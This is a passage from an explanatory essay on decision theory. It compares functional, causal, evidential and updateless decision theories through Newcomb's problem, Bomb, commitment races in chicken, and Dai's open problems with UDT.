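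One could ask instead which theory an engineer should build into an agent to give it the best life. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers this a sensible question but thinks the answer depends on the environment and on what the agent cares about. Selfish agents might do better with FDT in a world like ours, since blackmailers would tend to leave them alone. But a CDT agent who is too proud to give in to blackmail has the same protection, and Schwarz would rather build that agent.

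He also describes a case in which followers of FDT seem to do worse. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. He therefore has the child if he follows FDT, whereas a follower of CDT would take his own existence as settled and stay childless.

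A reader objected that the story is inconsistent if every generation is certain to choose alike, since there must have been a first father whose own existence was not at stake. Schwarz replied that he meant only that father and son would probably choose alike. The verdict then depends on whether the man should still treat his own existence as at stake in his choice. He should if the right policy is the one that was best before anyone knew he would be born.

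### A good disposition and a bad act

Both sides agree that someone who can bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes the forecast should do so. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, denies that this makes taking one box a rational decision. If the agent has bound herself, she has no decision left to make when the boxes arrive, and otherwise it is too late for her to influence the forecast.

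Perhaps everyone should bind themselves now to take one box in any Newcomb problem, including those they don't foresee. A person with this disposition could act on it deliberately rather than blindly, by choosing whatever people who fare well in such problems are disposed to choose. Schwarz counts FDT and Meacham's theory among the views based on this idea.

But he doubts that the disposition is beneficial in general. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the opaque box contains $1 million only if a demon has worked out that the agent would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone, including followers of FDT, takes both boxes in Revenge. Those who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000.

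Suppose an agent initially thinks she will face the original problem with probability n and Revenge with probability m, and that the demons never err. Then

- being disposed to take one box in the original problem is worth 1,000,000n + 1,000m;
- being disposed to take both is worth 1,000n + 1,001,000m.

The first disposition is better only if n is more than about 1.001 times m. A reader replied to Schwarz that people constantly trust those they judge trustworthy and rarely punish them for being trustworthy, so situations like the original problem are far more common. Schwarz answered that people in such situations usually also care about fairness and their reputations, so their payoffs may differ from those in Newcomb's problem.

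Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude Revenge as unfair, because they claim only that FDT does better when the outcome depends on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem at hand. Schwarz sees no relevant difference, since a demon rewards a disposition in both cases. Revenge doesn't refute UDT, because an updateless agent who thought Revenge was the more likely problem would take both boxes in the original. But it does show that calling one-boxing the better disposition requires some view of what the world is like.

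In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposes using CDT to judge acts and dispositions separately. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even if it is better to be a cooperator, for example because others can read one's character. He also criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for switching between several things a theory might assess, including single acts, whole lives and average results over many repetitions.

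On this view, one can admire the hitchhiker's disposition to pay the motorist and still call her payment a mistake. This is consistent, but it is awkward advice for a clear-thinking hitchhiker. As in the toxin puzzle, she will find it hard to intend to pay if she expects to regard paying as a mistake when the time comes.

CDT has difficulties with sequences of choices too. Its defenders rely on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a challenge from Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, who argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts supports it equally for sequences of acts. CDT appears to violate the principle when it is applied to sequences.

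Schwarz has also constructed a case where you shouldn't follow the best plan. A left-hand door leads to a box containing $7. A right-hand door leads to a black box and a white box, both opaque, and you may take one of them. A psychologist has worked out which of these two you would take, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. Suppose you think you are equally likely to take the black box or the white one.

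Under CDT, planning to go right and take the black box is worth $5, because you think the $10 is equally likely to be in either box. Planning to take the white box is also worth $5, so going left for $7 is the best plan. Yet if you go right and then choose, you will take the box the psychologist expected and get $10. The mistake comes from comparing the plans causally. If the forecast depends on her decision procedure, a follower of FDT values either plan to go right at $10, so she goes right.

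### How does the predictor do it?

Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the debate has lasted so long because people rarely picture how the prediction works. In one method he describes, which is already feasible, the predictor sorts people into categories using facts such as their height, place of birth and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then finds out how often people in each category take one box.

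Suppose 80% of people belong to a category where 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a category where 55% do. The predictor forecasts that everyone in the smaller category and a random 14% of the larger one will take one box. It then correctly predicts the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, which is far more accurate than is necessary for EDT to recommend one box. But a participant who knew her category and the predictor's rule would learn nothing more about the money from her own choice, so she would take both boxes even under EDT.

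Neal argues that you should take both boxes when the predictor works this way. He illustrates this with an impersonal version in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everyone. It fills every opaque box if most of the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Suppose you know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which one. If you consider yourself typical, your own choice is evidence of what the majority does. Under EDT, taking one box is then worth 800,000 and taking both is worth 201,000.

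But all participants in the same population find the same thing in the opaque box, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. This is true even though one-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor. Neal therefore recommends taking both boxes here too.

Neal then extends the argument to forecasts about individuals. Your choice is evidence about the forecast only because you share some causes with the people the predictor studied, such as genes, religion or books you have all read. If you knew exactly what these causes were, you would take both boxes, whatever they turned out to be. He concludes that you should also take both when you don't know the causes.

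A follower of EDT can reject this last step. Ahmed replies to a similar argument that an act can be evidence about the money before you learn the causes but not afterwards, so the right choice may differ between the two situations. Neal objects that this leads to strange behaviour in the smoking case. Suppose the gene that causes cancer also affects which decision theory a person follows. A follower of EDT who doesn't know whether she has the gene will abstain from smoking, but she would pay a small fee to find out and would then smoke whatever the result. Neal finds this clearly irrational, though someone who cares about what her act indicates has a reason for each step.

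Neal thinks an almost perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail. He assumes that the simulation would be conscious and would care about the real person. The participant is then in the same position as if Omega had predicted her choice by running a copy of her, so she should take one box even under CDT.

Neal's conclusions conflict with FDT less than they appear to. MacAskill observes that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Such a predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT could accept this result. They would then agree with Neal about forecasts based on categories and about forecasts based on simulations. MacAskill thinks this would make FDT much less appealing, because people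 who favour one box don't usually care how the predictor works.

It would also make the advice depend on a boundary that is hard to draw. MacAskill imagines a series of processes that could determine whether the box is full, from a simple brain lesion to a sophisticated predictor. Somewhere along the series, FDT's advice changes from taking both boxes to taking one. He also doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly where ours shows none. It runs the same algorithm as ours if the sign means "positive" in that country, and a different one if it means "negative".

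The first of these problems is manageable if dependence on the agent's procedure comes in degrees. EDT's advice also changes at a threshold, when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, but the two options are almost equally good at that point. The calculator example poses a harder problem, because a follower of FDT has to know what else runs her procedure before she can compare her options. Demski replies that UDT gives clear answers in single-player games without settling that question, and that other theories face similar problems once they apply to agents who are computer programs.

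### A bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take it you will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she expected you to take Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

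Under CDT and EDT, you pay the $100. Under FDT, you take Left, because if your decision procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would be no bomb. A policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time, whereas taking Left harms you only if the predictor errs. Taking Left is therefore better ex ante unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars.

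MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows for certain what each act would bring should choose the act with the best result. In Bomb, the agent knows both results for certain, and one of them is a horrible death.

In a comment under the critique, Dai pointed out that MacAskill hadn't specified what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person sees an empty Left box, she takes it. A real person who sees a bomb can then infer that the predictor has made its one-in-10²⁴ error, and UDT recommends Right. The objection works only if the simulated person also sees a bomb. A later version, in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026), removes the ambiguity by stating that the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing the bomb.

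Defenders of FDT must then justify taking Left. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) emphasises that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. The defence needs this premise, which implies that a different choice would have gone with a different forecast. But you already know what the forecast was, so the defence also needs a reason to give weight to a situation you know you are not in.

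Demski argues that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify exactly how agents come to face it. That procedure determines how likely each situation is, and on this view one should judge agents by how well they do on average across all of them. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. Taking Left is therefore the best policy under the probabilities that define the problem.

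The argument is valid if the average is what matters. MacAskill would deny that, because you are not choosing for the people who found no bomb. Each side can explain how the other's standard leads to its verdict, but neither has an argument that would persuade someone who rejects its own standard.

A person can pay the motorist and still refuse to take Left. The hitchhiker passes Gauthier's test because she has actually benefited from being disposed to pay, but the person facing the bomb has gained nothing from being disposed to take Left. If she had been disposed to take Right, she would lose $100 but live. All the benefits of her policy go to versions of her who never see a bomb, much as the benefits of paying Omega go to those who see heads.

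### Which original probabilities?

MacAskill suspected that judging a choice by one's original probabilities would mean ignoring what one has learned. For example, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found that she prefers hummus would still have to choose avocado. Demski answered that the best policy by her original probabilities is to choose whichever she turns out to prefer. This answers the sandwich example but doesn't explain where the original probabilities come from.

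In a puzzle, the description provides the probabilities. Someone who found a bomb and a note would have to work out how likely she had previously thought it was that a nearly infallible predictor would simulate her, and how likely that somebody would leave a bomb and a false note. If the second was much more likely, taking Left would be the worse policy even when judged in advance. MacAskill makes the related point that which decision theory to wish on one's child depends on which predictors she will meet. In a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, one would hope that she followed a different theory.

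Choosing a policy using early probabilities also changes the value of information. I. J. Good argued in 1967 that an informed decision always has at least as high an expected utility as an uninformed one. Schwarz calls this clearly false as a general claim, and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is one exception. An updateless agent guards against such cases by deciding in advance which information will affect her choices.

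The researcher Martín Soto argues that using new information involves a trade-off. An agent who lets her action depend on what she learns about another agent can respond well to that agent, but the other may exploit her responsiveness. Ignoring what she learns prevents this kind of exploitation, but she may then respond badly. Which information she should use depends on her beliefs, so agents with different original probabilities may adopt policies that clash.

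The game of chicken shows what is at stake. As before, a driver gets 5 if only the other swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −100 if neither does. Suppose the other driver is either an adapter, who predicts her policy and makes the best response, or someone who will drive straight on whatever she does. If her policy is to swerve whenever the other has committed to driving on, an adapter will commit, so she gets −1 either way. If her policy is never to swerve, she gets 5 from an adapter and −100 from the other kind. With probability a of meeting an adapter, never swerving is worth

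5a − 100(1 − a)

This is more than −1 if a is above about 0.94. So two drivers who each start out 95% sure that the other will adapt both choose the policy of never swerving. When they meet, each can see that the other is not going to swerve. Each would gain 99 by swerving, but their policies require them to drive on.

In Yudkowsky's view, an updateless agent learns by reacting to news in the way her earlier self would have wanted, so she neither refuses to learn nor fears information. She should never need to stay ignorant unless someone punishes her specifically for knowing something, and doing so should hurt the punisher too.

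Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, and that updatelessness is exactly right for someone who only wants to maximise expected value by her original probabilities. He objects that she has to decide how to use information before she has it, and may decide badly. He doesn't expect greater intelligence to remove this problem. As a Go player improves, it gets easier for her to beat a human but not a copy of herself, and agents who get better at coordinating may also get better at taking a larger share.

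Yudkowsky answers the charge that updateless agents avoid information well, but he doesn't show that two such agents will start with probabilities that lead them to compatible policies. Soto doesn't show that capable agents' starting probabilities will usually lead them to incompatible policies, either. The two drivers crash because each is wrong about the other, and neither Yudkowsky nor Soto answers the factual question of whether highly intelligent agents would make that mistake.

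A possible compromise is an agent who doesn't update on what she observes but uses everything she has calculated. She never has a reason to avoid thinking, so she is less likely to rush into a commitment. But she would still lose the million to a predictor she can simulate. She would also refuse to pay Omega if it replaced the coin with a distant digit of pi and she had calculated that digit. Soto doubts that the line between observing and calculating is sharp, and points out that other agents might not accept the same restriction.

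### Dai's doubts about UDT

In 2023, Dai published a reassessment that is much more cautious than many defences of these theories. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, suggests that FDT's supporters may have made a mistake by presenting it as a clear advance. Academic philosophers might have taken more interest in the claim that this line of research had uncovered new problems. Dai was "really not sure" that UDT was even on the right track, and listed seven problems that, as far as Dai knew, nobody had definitively solved:

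1. People seem to care especially about themselves, and UDT has no place for this.
2. Commitment races can turn on who works something out first, and it is unclear how an agent could be updateless about her own calculations.
3. UDT treats disagreements about how to reason from one's own existence as differences in preference, without explaining where the preferences come from.
4. A few followers of CDT can do better than everyone else in a population that mostly follows TDT or UDT.
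5. Game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
6. UDT assumes that an agent can read her own source code, which humans can't do.
7. Nobody has settled how to define what would follow if a computation gave a different answer, or whether the definitions would lead to sensible decisions.

The first problem bears most directly on whether following the best policy can be a mistake. Suppose a selfish woman knows that someone is about to copy her. Before the copying, she may care equally about both people who will remember being her. Afterwards, each cares about herself. So she would want to bind them in advance to help each other, but each will later want to be free of the obligation. UDT avoids this conflict by giving the agent preferences about how the world as a whole should go, with no special concern for whichever person she turns out to be.

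Dai had raised the same issue about Bomb. Under UDT, an agent who sees the bomb and might be the simulation cares what happens to the real person either way, so she takes Left. An agent who cares only about herself takes Right, because if she is the simulation, her choice won't affect what happens to her, and if she is real, she will burn to death if she takes Left. Dai concluded that this version of the argument against UDT works for humans, but not necessarily for AI systems, whose designers could leave out such selfishness.

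The third problem is how to weight an agent's copies, much as the absent-minded driver could count either trips or arrivals. Suppose an agent knows that a coin toss determined whether there is one copy of her or a hundred. People disagree about whether her own existence makes a hundred copies more likely. An updateless agent doesn't need to settle this, because she keeps the probability of each outcome at ½ and decides only how much each copy's payoff matters. If she adds the payoffs, she acts as if a hundred copies were more likely, and if she averages them, she acts as if the two outcomes were equally likely. Her original probabilities don't tell her whether to add or average, because that depends on what she values.
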